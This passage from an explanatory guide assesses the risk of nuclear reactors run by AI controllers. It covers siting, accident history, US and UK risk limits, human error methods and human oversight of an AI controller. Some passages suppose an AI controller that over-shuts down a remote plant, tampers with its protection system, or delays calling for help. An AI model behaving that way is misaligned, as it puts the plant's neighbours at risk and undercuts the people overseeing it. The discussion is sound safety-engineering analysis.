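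The NRC points out that research reactors, with powers of up to tens of megawatts, already operate in densely populated areas, often at universities. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology runs a 6 MW reactor in the middle of Cambridge. These reactors support the case for putting a small core near people, but they provide little evidence about whether one could run unattended, because they have licensed operators.

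If a permit lets a plant stand anywhere in a large area, such as a county, the assessor can't count its neighbours. The safe approach is to assume a site that combines the densest population, the poorest dispersion and the longest wait for a repair crew found anywhere in that area. These may occur in different places, so the assumed site may be worse than any real one. An owner who finds that too strict can ask for a permit that covers a smaller area.

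Part 57 was still a proposal in late October 2026, and the executive order behind all these reforms set 23 November as the deadline for its final version. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations finalised under that order.

### What happened at Chernobyl and Fukushima

The Chernobyl reactor in Soviet Ukraine had a thermal power of 3,200 MW, about the same as the large example plant. It exploded in April 1986 and burned for ten days with no containment building around it. Three reactors melted down at Fukushima Daiichi. Together they had about twice the power of the Chernobyl reactor, but their containments held back much more of the radioactive material.

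| | Chernobyl, 1986 | Fukushima Daiichi, 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Caesium-137 released to the air | About 85,000 trillion becquerels | 6,000 to 20,000 trillion becquerels |
| People who left their homes | About 116,000 in 1986 and 220,000 later | About 160,000 at the peak |
| Land still closed | Nearly 5,000 km² | About 300 km² |
| Deaths within months from the explosion or radiation | 30 | None |
| Estimated cost | Hundreds of billions of dollars | 23.4 trillion yen (about $160 billion) |

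The figures for the releases and for Chernobyl's evacuees and early deaths come from the UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR). The Chernobyl Forum, a group of UN agencies and the three most affected governments, estimated the cost of Chernobyl, and the Japanese government estimated the cost of Fukushima in 2023.

All 30 early deaths at Chernobyl were among plant staff and emergency workers. The Chernobyl Forum projected that radiation might eventually cause up to 4,000 cancer deaths among the 600,000 most exposed people. Over 100,000 of them would die of cancer anyway, so researchers can't identify the extra deaths. They could detect an increase in thyroid cancer because it is rare in children. UNSCEAR counted about 19,000 cases by 2015 among people from the affected regions who were under 18 at the time of the accident, and attributed roughly a quarter of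 them to radiation. Most of these patients survived. Contaminated milk was the main cause of the radiation-related cases, and a prompt ban would have prevented many of them.

UNSCEAR found no harm to Fukushima residents' health that it could attribute directly to radiation, and it expects none large enough to detect. The Japanese government has attributed one worker's death from lung cancer to the radiation. The evacuation did far more harm. More than 50 hospital patients and nursing home residents died during or soon after hurried transfers, some of them after hours on buses without medical care. Officials in Fukushima Prefecture attribute over 2,300 deaths, mostly among older people, to the hardships that followed the disaster. Some of these deaths would have happened without the nuclear accident, because the earthquake and tsunami also destroyed homes and hospitals.

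Doses were low partly because people left and partly because the wind blew most of the material out to sea, so the low doses don't show that everyone should have stayed. But for a frail patient in a solid building, a few days indoors would probably have been safer than evacuation by bus. The NRC now takes a similar view. It warns that protective measures carry their own risks, and it would reserve immediate evacuation for the most severe accidents.

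This affects an AI-run plant in a way that dose calculations don't capture. If the software can declare a general emergency on its own, a false alarm might make thousands of people evacuate when there is no release. Requiring a person's approval first might delay a real alarm until it is too late for the people living closest. Both mistakes do more harm when more people live inside the zone.

### What remoteness improves and what it makes worse

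Distance from towns reduces the number of people exposed, the dose each of them receives and the number who might have to evacuate. It also gives the authorities more time to respond. These benefits are large, and they hold however badly the controller behaves, because it cannot change the distance.

Some harms are the same wherever the plant is. A repair crew beside a damaged reactor receives the same dose in the Arctic as in a suburb. The same amount of caesium falls on the ground, and land where nobody lives may still feed people. After Chernobyl, caesium built up in the lichen that reindeer eat in Norway and Sweden, more than a thousand kilometres away, and Sámi herders faced restrictions on reindeer meat for decades. But a shutdown can do more harm at a remote site. A city can usually draw on other power stations, but a northern village with one microreactor and a broken diesel generator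 could lose its heating in midwinter, so an AI that shuts the reactor down at every doubtful reading is not automatically safe there.

Remote sites also have disadvantages. Spare parts take longer to arrive, the nearest fire service may be a few volunteers, and the data link may depend on a single satellite dish. One winter storm can break the link, ground the repair crew's aircraft and raise demand for heat at once.

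A long delay can matter a lot because decay heat keeps warming the core. If no heat could escape, the microreactor's 20 tonnes of graphite would be about 150°C hotter after a day and about 600°C hotter after a week. If the core normally runs at 700°C, a crew would find it at 850°C after a day or 1,300°C after a week. TRISO fuel should survive that, since engineers generally design it to withstand about 1,600°C, but nearby steel parts may not. In practice some heat would escape, so these figures are pessimistic. Still, the owner of a remote plant has to show that the plant can stay safe without a crew for the longest likely delay, while the owner of a plant near a city might only need to show this for a day or two.

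A remote site therefore makes human help less necessary but also slower to arrive. It suits a plant with passive safety, but not one that needs people to fix problems. Having few neighbours also doesn't mean that those neighbours have agreed to the risk.

### The two example plants on Earth

Moving the 3,000 MW plant away from the city helps a great deal by putting fewer people at risk from the AI's mistakes, but it doesn't make those mistakes rarer and can't replace the barriers. On the calm night used above, moving the nearest person from 400 metres to 4 km raises the share of the iodine that could escape without giving that person more than 10 mSv from one part in 800,000 to one part in 18,000. At 16 km the limit is about one part in 4,000, which is still slightly stricter than the microreactor's limit at 400 metres. Few sites in a populated country have nobody within 16 km. Even at such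 a site, a controller that could melt the core and open the containment might contaminate thousands of square kilometres.

The 10 MW microreactor could go on more than one kind of site. The difficulty with an industrial site is that people would be very close by. If the bounding accident gives 10 mSv at 400 metres, the plume formula gives nearly 150 mSv at 100 metres, where factory workers might be, though turbulence around the buildings would lower that somewhat. The owner would need either better evidence that the fuel retains its iodine or a wider strip of empty land, which is expensive in a town. The advantages of an industrial site are that a repair crew could arrive within hours and the factory could buy its power elsewhere during a shutdown.

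On a remote site, the same accident might expose only a handful of people to more than a few millisieverts, and the owner can probably afford a wide boundary. The harder tasks at such a site are keeping the core cool through a week of bad weather and keeping the village warm while the reactor is off.

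## Step 3: Choose a risk limit and derive how rarely the plant may fail

Once an assessor knows how large a dose the worst accident could give and how many people it could reach, they can work out how rare it must be. Engineers usually give an accident's frequency per reactor-year, meaning one reactor running for one year. In a fleet of 100 reactors, an accident expected once in 10,000 reactor-years would happen about once a century.

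The simplest measure of risk multiplies frequency by harm. An accident that kills 100 people once in 10,000 years causes an average of 0.01 deaths a year, and so does one that kills one person once in 100 years. People disagree about whether these are equally bad, and the answer matters much more for large plants than for small ones.

### Farmer's line

Early US regulators judged sites by assuming a severe accident. They didn't estimate how likely it was, so they never put a number on the risk they were accepting, as NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* recounts. In 1967 F. R. Farmer of the UK Atomic Energy Authority proposed a limit that included frequency. It can be drawn as a line on a graph, with the size of the release along the bottom, in curies of iodine-131, and its yearly frequency up the side. Accidents below the line are acceptable. (The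 release of 100 trillion becquerels used in Step 2 is about 2,700 curies.)

The slope of such a line reflects a value judgement. On logarithmic axes, a slope of −1 means that a release ten times larger must be ten times rarer, so the average amount released per year is the same all along the line. With a slope of −2, it must be a hundred times rarer, which puts extra weight on large accidents.

Farmer's line gave engineers a way to compare sites by risk. Beattie (1975) assumed that a reactor just met the line, calculated the highest risk to any member of the public, and suggested that this risk would be negligible. US guidance for advanced reactors now includes a similar line. One point on it pairs a dose of 750 rem (7.5 Sv) at the edge of the exclusion area with a frequency of once in two million years. The NRC warns designers not to treat the line as a legal limit.

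### The US safety goals

The NRC adopted its safety goals in 1986, seven years after a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and hasn't changed them since. They say that a nuclear plant should add no significant risk to the lives and health of individuals or society. The NRC judges this by two numerical objectives:

- **Early death:** For an average person within a mile of the site boundary, the risk of dying soon after a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk of dying in all other accidents. That comes to about one in two million per year.
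- **Cancer:** For people within 10 miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1% of the risk from all other causes, or about one in 500,000 per year.

Checking these objectives directly means modelling the weather, the evacuation and everyone's dose, so for existing reactors the NRC uses two simpler measures. Serious core damage should happen less than once in 10,000 reactor-years, and a large release that escapes before the neighbours can leave should happen less than once in 100,000. The second measure keeps the risk within one in two million if such a release would kill no more than 5% of the people within a mile, because 5% of one in 100,000 is one in two million. Both measures come from experience with large water-cooled reactors. For a microreactor whose fuel can't melt in the same way, an assessor would do better to calculate the health risks directly.

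The NRC decided in 1990 that risk calculations were too uncertain for the goals to serve as licensing requirements. It uses the goals mainly to judge whether its rules as a whole are strict enough.

The goals have a more serious gap when used to choose a site, because they limit the risk to an average person, however many people live nearby. A plant would just meet the cancer objective if it had an accident once in 10,000 years that killed 2% of everyone within 10 miles. That accident would kill 160 people at the countryside density used in Step 2 and 48,000 at the city density. This is an extreme case, since the wind would normally carry a release in one direction, but it shows that a plant can meet the objective equally well in either place.

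The goals also set no limit on contaminated land, so a release that closed thousands of square kilometres could meet both objectives if everyone evacuated in time. NRC staff considered such a limit in 2000 but found the calculations too uncertain.

### The UK framework

Britain's general safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), divides risks into three regions. It set out this approach in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* and later extended it to other industries in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. For a member of the public, a yearly risk of death above one in 10,000 is normally unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Between the two, the risk is tolerable only if the owner has made it as low as reasonably practicable.

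"Reasonably practicable" has traditionally meant that the owner must add a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Suppose a mechanical stop on the control rods costs £50,000 and, for 40 years, removes a 1-in-100,000 yearly chance of an accident that would kill ten people. It prevents an average of 0.004 deaths over that time. If preventing a death is valued at £2 million, the benefit is £8,000. If "grossly disproportionate" means more than ten times the benefit, the owner must fit the stop because it costs less than £80,000. If the owner only has to add measures that cost no more than their benefit, it can leave the stop out.

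The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Britain's nuclear regulator, turns the framework into numbers in ONR's *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014). For the combined risk of all accidents at a site, it uses the same two figures, one in 10,000 and one in a million. For each plant on the site, it also sets targets by dose:

| Dose to a person off the site | Upper level | Objective |
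|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 1 mSv | Once a year | Once in 100 years |
| 1 to 10 mSv | Once in 10 years | Once in 1,000 years |
| 10 to 100 mSv | Once in 100 years | Once in 10,000 years |
| 100 mSv to 1 Sv | Once in 1,000 years | Once in 100,000 years |
| Above 1 Sv | Once in 10,000 years | Once in a million years |

The upper levels work like Farmer's line with a slope of −1. At the top of each of the first four bands, multiplying the frequency by the dose and by a 5% cancer risk per sievert gives the same risk, 5 in 100,000 per year. ONR adds the risks from all five bands, treating any dose above 1 Sv as fatal, and gets 3 in 10,000 per year. Allowing for weather lowers this to about 2 in 100,000, because the wind usually blows the release away from any one house.

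These are targets for inspectors, and meeting them doesn't end the owner's legal duty to reduce risk further where practicable. The system is also changing. The *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* recommended that the government, instead of individual regulators, define how much risk is tolerable. It also proposed replacing gross disproportion with a test of what is proportionate, as the law firm Burges Salmon explains. The government accepted all 47 recommendations in March 2026, but *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reports that some of its clarified definitions of risk were more than 90 days late by the end of September. ONR is also revising its principles and planned to publish the new version in December 2026.

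### From a risk limit to an allowed frequency

A risk limit and a dose together determine how often an accident may happen:

allowed frequency = risk limit ÷ chance of death given the accident

This example uses a risk limit of one in a million per year, the UK's broadly acceptable level, which lies between the NRC's two objectives. If the chance of fatal cancer is 5% per sievert, a dose of 10 mSv carries a chance of 0.01 × 0.05, or one in 2,000. Dividing one in a million by one in 2,000 gives the highest accident frequency the limit allows, 0.002 a year, or once in 500 years. For a dose of 1 Sv, the chance is one in 20, so the limit allows an accident with that dose only once in 50,000 years.

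The AI can't use the whole allowance, because earthquakes, broken pipes and faulty welds cause accidents too. In 1985 the NRC's independent advisory committee on reactor safety supported limiting any single issue to about a tenth of a numerical objective. ONR suggests a similar share for any one class of accident. The last column of the table shows the AI's share, set at a tenth.

| Dose in the accident | Chance of death | Allowed from all causes | Allowed from the controller |
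|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mSv | 0.05% | Once in 500 years | Once in 5,000 years |
| 100 mSv | 0.5% | Once in 5,000 years | Once in 50,000 years |
| 1 Sv | 5% | Once in 50,000 years | Once in 500,000 years |
| 5 Sv | About 50% | Once in 500,000 years | Once in 5 million years |

In the last row, untreated radiation sickness would cause most of the deaths, so the cancer figure no longer applies.

These frequencies are for accidents, so the AI may make dangerous mistakes more often if something else usually stops them. Suppose a separate protection system fails once in 1,000 times it is needed. The AI could then make a mistake that would cause a 1 Sv accident if not stopped once in 500 years and still stay within its share. This works only if the two failures are independent, so the AI must have no way to affect the protection system. Even a rate of once in 500 years is hard to prove by testing,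 as Step 5 explains.

### What the calculation assumes

The formula covers only one kind of accident. A real plant can have many, so the assessor has to multiply each one's frequency by its chance of killing the person, add up the results, and compare the total with the limit. If several plants could harm the same person, their risks add up too.

It also puts that person directly downwind in every accident. If the wind blows towards their house in only one accident out of ten, accidents could happen ten times as often for the same risk. An assessor who doesn't yet know the site should leave out this allowance for wind direction, and may need the margin to cover other errors.

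A yearly average can hide a dangerous month. If a new version of the AI makes the plant ten times as risky for one month before the owner fixes it, the average risk for the year rises by only 75%. ONR doesn't accept short duration as the sole justification for a higher risk. A sensible assessor would apply the limit separately to the weeks after each update.

The most disputed assumption is the cancer risk at low doses. The 5% figure comes largely from people who received much higher doses, including survivors of the atomic bombs in Japan, and regulators extend it proportionally to small doses. The NRC's staff recommended the same figure for doses received slowly, expressed as 500 fatal cancers per million person-rem. Some critics think the body repairs small amounts of damage, so 10 mSv may do no harm. Other researchers cite studies of nuclear workers in which cancer rises with dose even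 at low levels.

If doses below 100 mSv were harmless, the limit of once in 500 years for the 10 mSv accident would disappear. If they were twice as harmful as regulators assume, the limit would become once in 1,000 years. A threshold at 100 mSv would not change the limit for a 1 Sv accident, but some estimates of cancer risk are about twice as high when people receive a large dose within hours, which would tighten that limit to once in 100,000 years. The dispute about low doses therefore matters a lot for a microreactor with strong barriers and very little for the worst accident at a large plant.

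### Accidents that kill many people

A limit on one person's risk doesn't account for how many others share it, so some regulators also limit societal risk, the chance that one accident harms many people. ONR sets a target for accidents that eventually kill 100 or more people. For all such accidents at a site, the upper level is once in 100,000 years and the objective is once in 10 million years. The death count includes both early deaths and later deaths from cancer in the UK population over 100 years.

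Suppose an accident would give the most exposed person a dose of 1 Sv and kill more than 100 people. The individual limit allows such an accident once in 50,000 years. ONR's upper level allows it once in 100,000 years, and its objective is once in 10 million years. If the controller were given a tenth of that objective, it would be allowed to cause such an accident only once in 100 million years.

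The calm-night release in Step 2 shows which plants could kill that many. With homes starting 400 metres away, 100 trillion becquerels of iodine gave the people of a city a total dose of 160 Sv. At 5% per sievert, that means about eight deaths. Reaching 100 would take a release 12.5 times larger:

| | Share of the iodine that would have to escape to kill 100 people |
|---|---|
| 3,000 MW plant, city | One part in 2,400 |
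| 3,000 MW plant, countryside | About 13% |
| 10 MW microreactor, city | About 12.5% |
| 10 MW microreactor, countryside | More than the reactor contains |

These calculations count only iodine inhaled within 20 km, so a full analysis would give smaller shares. The large plant would still be far more likely to exceed the threshold near the city than in the countryside. Even in a city, the microreactor would exceed it only after a major failure of its barriers.

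Many of the predicted deaths would come from small doses to large numbers of people, so the dispute over low doses also applies here. ONR warns against predicting cancer deaths by adding up trivial doses. It also intends the target to represent other harms, such as environmental damage and clean-up costs, which is a good reason to keep such a limit even if the death count is doubtful. But the same target applies to an accident that kills 100 people and one that kills 10,000, so an assessor of a plant near a large city may want a stricter limit for the larger accident.

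### Should catastrophes count for more?

Some people would judge a plant only by its expected harm, the deaths in each accident multiplied by its frequency. They argue that a death is equally bad whether the person dies alone or with a thousand others, and that money spent preventing one very rare disaster might save more lives elsewhere. Cost-benefit analysis usually works this way. In 1983 the NRC tried a guideline of $1,000 for each person-rem avoided, which is about $2 million per death if the risk of death is 5% per sievert. Its 1986 policy left the figure out, but the NRC still weighs costs against benefits when it considers improvements beyond the basic level of safety.

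Expected harm also makes it easier to compare nuclear power with the alternatives. In 1980 the NRC's advisory committee used an estimate that pollution from a coal plant kills 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity, which is slightly more electricity than the 3,000 MW plant produces in a year. On those figures, rejecting a nuclear plant in favor of coal could lead to more deaths than building it. The comparison is a much weaker argument for full autonomy, because the alternative to an AI-run reactor may be the same reactor with human operators.

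The main weakness of expected harm is that, for the largest accidents, it multiplies a huge harm by a tiny frequency that nobody has been able to check. An accident that would kill 10,000 people has an expected harm of 0.01 deaths a year if it happens once in a million years, and 1 death a year if it happens once in 10,000 years. With a new AI controller, the frequency estimate could plausibly be wrong by that factor of 100.

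The advisory committee proposed giving extra weight to catastrophes, using a coefficient of 1.2 for early deaths. If this is applied as an exponent, as is usual, 1,000 early deaths in one accident count as about 4,000. Large accidents cause harm beyond deaths. People are evacuated, land is closed, and a government may shut down other plants. The NRC cited the loss of public confidence as one reason to prevent severe core damage.

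Any particular weight is hard to justify, though. In the early 1980s, engineers at the US company General Atomics offered two possible limits for an accident expected once in 10,000 years. One allowed 100 cancer deaths and the other 0.1, depending on how much priority society gave to the risk. A weight can also lead to odd choices. Taken literally, the coefficient of 1.2 would justify accepting 3,900 separate deaths to prevent 1,000 in a single accident. It would be clearer to estimate the evacuation, the lost land and the damage to public trust separately, and give each death the same weight.

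Others would refuse any plant whose worst accident is intolerable, however unlikely that accident is. Germany's Ethics Commission for a Safe Energy Supply, which the government appointed after Fukushima, described this position in 2011 alongside the more usual weighing of risks. The best argument for it is that engineers can often put an upper limit on the size of an accident with some confidence, while its probability depends on failures nobody has seen yet. If the damage would also be irreversible, a society can't learn from the first accident and do better next time. ONR takes a milder view. Where the hazard is very high or the risk very uncertain, it may "concentrate primarily on the hazard", but it doesn't require inspectors to reject the plant.

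Strict refusal has serious problems. Someone has to decide which accidents are intolerable and which are too far-fetched to count, and the second decision depends on probability, which the rule was meant to leave out. The rule also gives an owner no credit for making a terrible accident a thousand times rarer. Applied consistently, it could also rule out large dams and many chemical plants. Refusing a plant can have its own worst case, such as the unheated northern village in Step 2.

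For the microreactor, the choice between these approaches makes little difference if the source term is right. An accident that gives 10 mSv at 400 metres would cause about 0.3 cancer deaths even if the reactor were in the city, and about 30 if a hundred times as much iodine escaped. For the large plant near a city, the choice can decide whether AI operation is acceptable. Someone who judges by expected harm might accept an AI that seems slightly safer than human operators, while someone who puts more weight on catastrophes would want much better evidence. The case for refusing AI control of the cooling and containment here is stronger than the case for refusing reactors in general, because the reactor can still run with human operators.

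## Step 4: Ask what human operators prevent and what they cause

Step 3 set an absolute limit for the controller, such as one 1 Sv accident in 500,000 years. An owner who wants to replace a crew with an AI should also compare it with the crew. Operators correct some faults and cause others, so the comparison has two parts:

accident frequency = (faults per year × chance that the operators fail to correct them) + accidents per year that the operators cause

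Suppose a plant has a fault that needs a human response once in 100 years. The crew fails to correct it 4% of the time, and also causes an accident of its own once in 5,000 years. Together, these give 0.0006 accidents a year, or about one in 1,700 years. Now suppose an AI fails to correct only 1% of the faults but causes an accident of its own once in 1,000 years. It would handle emergencies better, but the plant would have an accident more often, about once in 900 years.

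### Putting a number on human error

Engineers use human reliability analysis to estimate how often people fail at a task. SPAR-H, a standard method that Idaho National Laboratory developed for the NRC, splits a task into diagnosis and action. Diagnosis covers everything from noticing a problem to deciding what to do, and action means carrying out the decision, for example by pressing a button. The method's starting values for ordinary conditions are one error in 100 diagnoses and one in 1,000 actions. Boring and Blackman (2007), in *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers*, trace these values to older handbooks.

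The analyst then adjusts these values for eight conditions: available time, stress, complexity, training, procedures, control and display design, fitness for duty, and how well the organisation runs its work. Suppose operators have about half an hour to realise that normal cooling has failed and open a valve that starts a backup.

| | Diagnosis | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Starting chance of failure | 1% | 0.1% |
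| High stress | × 2 | × 2 |
| Moderately complex problem | × 2 | No change |
| Result | 4% | 0.2% |

Adding the two results gives 4.2%, or about one failure in 24 attempts.

Now suppose a display also shows, wrongly, that the backup valve is already open. SPAR-H multiplies the chance of a wrong diagnosis by 50 for a misleading display, which would make it 200%. When three or more conditions are bad, the method therefore uses a corrected formula:

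chance of failure = (N × M) ÷ (N × (M − 1) + 1)

Here N is the starting chance and M is the product of all the multipliers. With N at 0.01 and M at 200, the chance is 67%. A single misleading light raises the chance far more than the stress and the complexity combined.

These numbers are rough. SPAR-H treats its result as the average of a wide range, and for 4.2% the middle 90% of that range runs from under 0.02% to about 16%. Some of the multipliers come from expert judgement, including all of those that lower the estimate for good conditions. Boring and Blackman also warn that the conditions may not multiply as the method assumes. Analysts can easily count the same problem twice, for instance if the stress in the example comes only from the problem's complexity. Whaley, Kelly and colleagues (2011), in *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance*, tell analysts to count both only if each would hurt performance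 on its own. Dropping one of them here would roughly halve the result.

The NRC's newer method, IDHEAS-ECA, models five mental functions: detection, understanding, decision-making, carrying out the action, and coordination between teams. This list helps show what an AI would have to replace. Software may be much better than a tired person at detecting a slow change in temperature, but that doesn't make it better at coordinating with a fire brigade.

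### Three Mile Island

The accident at Three Mile Island began at 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, when the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. Pressure in the reactor rose, a relief valve opened to let steam out, and the reactor shut down automatically within seconds. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open and cooling water began to drain away. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed.

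Two minutes later, emergency pumps started automatically and injected about 3,800 litres of water a minute. The operators used the water level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the cooling circuit, to judge how much water the reactor held. That level was rising, and they had been trained never to let the tank fill completely, because the pressure would then be hard to control. Within about five minutes of the first fault, they had stopped one emergency pump and cut the flow from the other to less than 380 litres a minute. Soon afterwards the water in the reactor started to boil. Steam bubbles pushed more water into the pressuriser, so the level there kept rising while the reactor emptied.

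Over 100 alarms went off, and the printer that listed them fell more than an hour and a half behind. The operators could have stopped the leak at any time by closing a backup valve, but nobody closed it for 2 hours and 22 minutes. Witnesses disagreed about who suggested closing it, but in two of the three accounts it was someone new to the problem, either an engineer on the telephone or a supervisor arriving for the next shift.

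In October 1979, the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island concluded that the core would not have been damaged if the operators had left the emergency pumps alone, even with the valve stuck open. It also blamed poor training, inadequate procedures and a badly designed control room.

Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had faced the same fault eighteen months earlier. A relief valve of the same kind stuck open, the level in the pressuriser rose, and they too interfered with the emergency injection. But they closed the backup valve after about 20 minutes, and the plant suffered no serious damage. It also helped that the reactor was running at only 9% of full power, so it produced much less decay heat. An engineer at the company that had built both reactors wrote in a memo that the same event at full power might well have uncovered the core. Neither the company nor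 the NRC passed the lesson on to other plants, so the crew at Three Mile Island had to diagnose the fault without it.

### Chernobyl

On 25 April 1986 the staff at Chernobyl were preparing to test whether a slowing turbine could still power the cooling pumps. They held the reactor at half power for about 11 hours with its emergency cooling blocked. When they reduced the power further, it fell to 30 MW, far below the 700 MW planned for the test. By then xenon, a gas that absorbs neutrons, had built up in the core. To overcome it, the operators pulled out almost all the control rods. They could raise the power only to 200 MW, but they decided to run the test anyway.

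The test began at 1:23 a.m. on 26 April. As the pumps slowed, more of the cooling water turned to steam, which in this design strengthened the chain reaction. The operators then started an emergency shutdown. As the control rods entered the core, the graphite sections at their lower ends displaced water and added reactivity in the lower part. The rods needed 18 seconds to go in fully, and the reactor exploded before then.

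Soviet experts at first blamed the operators almost entirely. *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a review by advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, moved much of the blame to the reactor's design. Plant rules had allowed the staff to block the emergency cooling with the chief engineer's approval, and the reviewers thought this had no effect on the accident. The staff had also disabled an automatic shutdown linked to the turbines, as the rules required at low power. Leaving it on might only have destroyed the reactor a little sooner.

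The reviewers still criticised the operators for changing the test on the spot and for pulling out too many rods. A rule required the operators to keep the equivalent of at least 15 rods in the core, but they thought it was meant to keep the power evenly spread and didn't know that breaking it could make an emergency shutdown dangerous. The computer that calculated the figure was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to update it. Engineers at another plant had discovered the fault in the rods in 1983. The chief designer told the other plants and promised changes, but never made them.

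Under Step 1, the assessor counts only protection that the controller can't reach. But the operators at Chernobyl made the shutdown rods dangerous without changing their design, by putting the core into a state where inserting the rods raised the power. The assessor should therefore also test the protection system from every state the controller can create, including those the rules forbid.

### Fukushima Daini

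The Fukushima Daini plant stands 12 km from Fukushima Daiichi and had four reactors of 1,100 MW (electric) each. All four shut down automatically when the earthquake struck on 11 March 2011. Less than an hour later, the tsunami flooded seven of the eight buildings that transferred the reactors' decay heat to the sea, and three reactors lost their normal cooling. Unlike Daiichi, the plant still had one working power line from outside, so the operators could read their instruments and keep pumping water into the cores. But they could not carry the heat away to the sea, and pressure was building up in the containments.

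That night the site superintendent, Naohiro Masuda, sent out four teams of ten to inspect the damage in the dark, with a tsunami warning still in force. He ordered replacement motors, and an air force plane delivered some of them. His staff wanted to run cables from the one reactor whose cooling still worked, but he refused because he didn't want to risk overloading it, according to *The Heroic Mission to Save Fukushima Daini*, a set of interviews Nippon.com published for the tenth anniversary. The staff brought most of the power from a waste-processing building 800 metres away instead.

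Masuda (2014) says in *East Japan Earthquake on March 11, 2011 and Emergency Response at Fukushima* that about 200 people laid 9 km of cable within a day. The time given in the interviews is 30 hours. The cable weighed about 5 kg per metre, or about 45 tonnes in total, and the job would normally take 20 people a month with machinery. When the motors arrived, the plant's own staff couldn't lift them off the truck because contractors had always done that work, so the few contractors still on site unloaded them.

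Cooling returned to the first of the three reactors at 1:24 a.m. on 14 March, about 58 hours after the tsunami. The managers thought they were two hours away from having to release steam from its containment. All four reactors were in a cold, stable state by the following morning.

The people at Daiichi worked just as hard as those at Daini, but they had lost nearly all their power and instruments, so Daini doesn't show that a determined crew can save any plant. Timing also helped Daini. The earthquake struck on a Friday afternoon, and about 500 people responded. On a Sunday night, far fewer people would have been at the plant, and blocked roads would have delayed the rest.

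An AI might have matched some of Masuda's decisions, such as refusing to overload the working system, but it could not have carried the cable. A plant that needs this kind of rescue can't safely run without people nearby, however good its controller is.

### Why counts of human error mislead

At both Three Mile Island and Daini, people acted on their own understanding of the plant, without a procedure that fitted the situation. At Three Mile Island they were wrong and overrode emergency cooling that was working, so an engineer who studies that accident will want to prevent people from overriding it. At Daini they were right, and the equipment had already failed. An engineer who studies Daini will therefore want hundreds of people on site.

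A designer can keep some of the benefit without the danger by letting the controller, human or AI, add cooling freely but making it hard to stop emergency cooling once it has started. The rule needs exceptions because too much water can also damage a cooling circuit, but it would have prevented the core damage at Three Mile Island without hindering anyone at Daini.

Statistics on human error, such as the 80% figure from the US Department of Energy handbook, leave out the accidents that people prevent. Suppose that, over many years, equipment faults threaten a group of plants 90 times. Operators correct 88 of the faults, and the other two become accidents. The operators' mistakes cause another eight. The records show ten accidents, 80% of them due to human error. Without the operators, and with nothing in their place, there would have been 90 accidents.

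The share also depends on how far back investigators trace the causes. In 1986 Chernobyl looked like a case of operators breaking rules, but by 1992 it looked much more like a design failure. At Three Mile Island, an investigator could blame the operator who cut the water, the engineer who designed the light, or the managers who ignored the warning from Davis-Besse.

However, crediting operators with every recovery would overstate how much they help. At Davis-Besse, they rescued the plant from a fault they had made worse. In other cases, an automatic system would have recovered the plant without them. For each recovery, an assessor needs to ask what would have happened if the operators had done nothing, and whether the proposed AI could have done what they did. Few plants keep records good enough to answer these questions, so the human baseline is uncertain too.

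### Keeping a person to supervise the AI

The compromise of letting the AI run the plant while a person watches and takes over if something goes wrong often disappoints, for reasons the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, but they leave people the parts they couldn't automate, which tend to be the hardest. The operator then gets less practice at running the plant and has to take over when it is behaving strangely. People are also poor at watching for rare events, and their attention starts to slip within about half an hour. These problems get worse as the automation improves.

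Suppose an AI needs help once every five years and five crews take turns supervising it. Each crew will face a real takeover about once every 25 years, so some operators will retire without seeing one. If the same crews supervise 20 such reactors from a remote centre, each crew will face almost one a year. Sharing operators therefore saves money and gives them more practice, though they will know each plant less well. Simulators help in either case, but only with problems that their designers anticipated.

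In the conference paper *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors*, Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues (2025) argue that a highly automated plant is acceptable only if control can pass between AI and human, in either direction, with acceptable risk. They list each step of a handover and ask what happens if the human or the machine skips it, does it at the wrong time or leaves it unfinished. For example, the AI might ask for help too late, or stop checking for faults before the operator has fully taken over. An operator might take control without understanding the plant's state, or return control to an AI that is still faulty.

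A real example involving ordinary automation occurred in 2010 at the Arkansas Nuclear One plant. Operators didn't properly complete a switch from automatic to manual control of the rods, and the reactor's power rose too high within about 40 seconds.

The test is useful because it turns a vague promise of human oversight into something engineers can examine. But Mascherona and colleagues only identify ways a handover can fail. They don't measure how often each happens, and they haven't yet applied the method to a real plant. They also assume that a reactor will always have a human supervisor, so the paper doesn't show that full autonomy is unsafe. An unattended plant would have no handovers, but the AI or the reactor's physics would have to deal with every problem a supervised AI could pass to a person.

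### How much time people have

A person can help only if there is enough time to understand the problem and act before damage occurs. The older handbook behind SPAR-H gives these figures for a control-room crew diagnosing one abnormal event:

| Time to make the diagnosis | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | Close to 100% |
| 20 minutes | 10% |
| 30 minutes | 1% |
| 1 hour | 0.1% |
| 1 day | 0.01% |

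Whaley and colleagues tell analysts to first subtract the time needed for the action from the time available. Suppose the fuel will overheat in an hour and somebody needs 25 minutes to reach a valve and open it. That leaves 35 minutes for diagnosis, so the chance of failure is about 1%. If an AI spends the first 15 minutes trying to fix the fault before it calls for help, only 20 minutes remain and the chance rises to about 10%. The true figure would probably be higher, because a supervisor who has just been called knows less than a crew that has followed events from the start. An AI should therefore call for help as soon as it detects a problem, even if it expects to solve it.

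The table is too optimistic when the evidence misleads people. The operators at Three Mile Island had more than two hours, but they spent most of that time believing the wrong explanation. Extra time helps most when operators get new information or are joined by someone who hasn't yet made up their mind.

People can't help in the fastest accidents, such as the surge in the chain reaction that destroyed SL-1, a small US Army reactor, in 1961.

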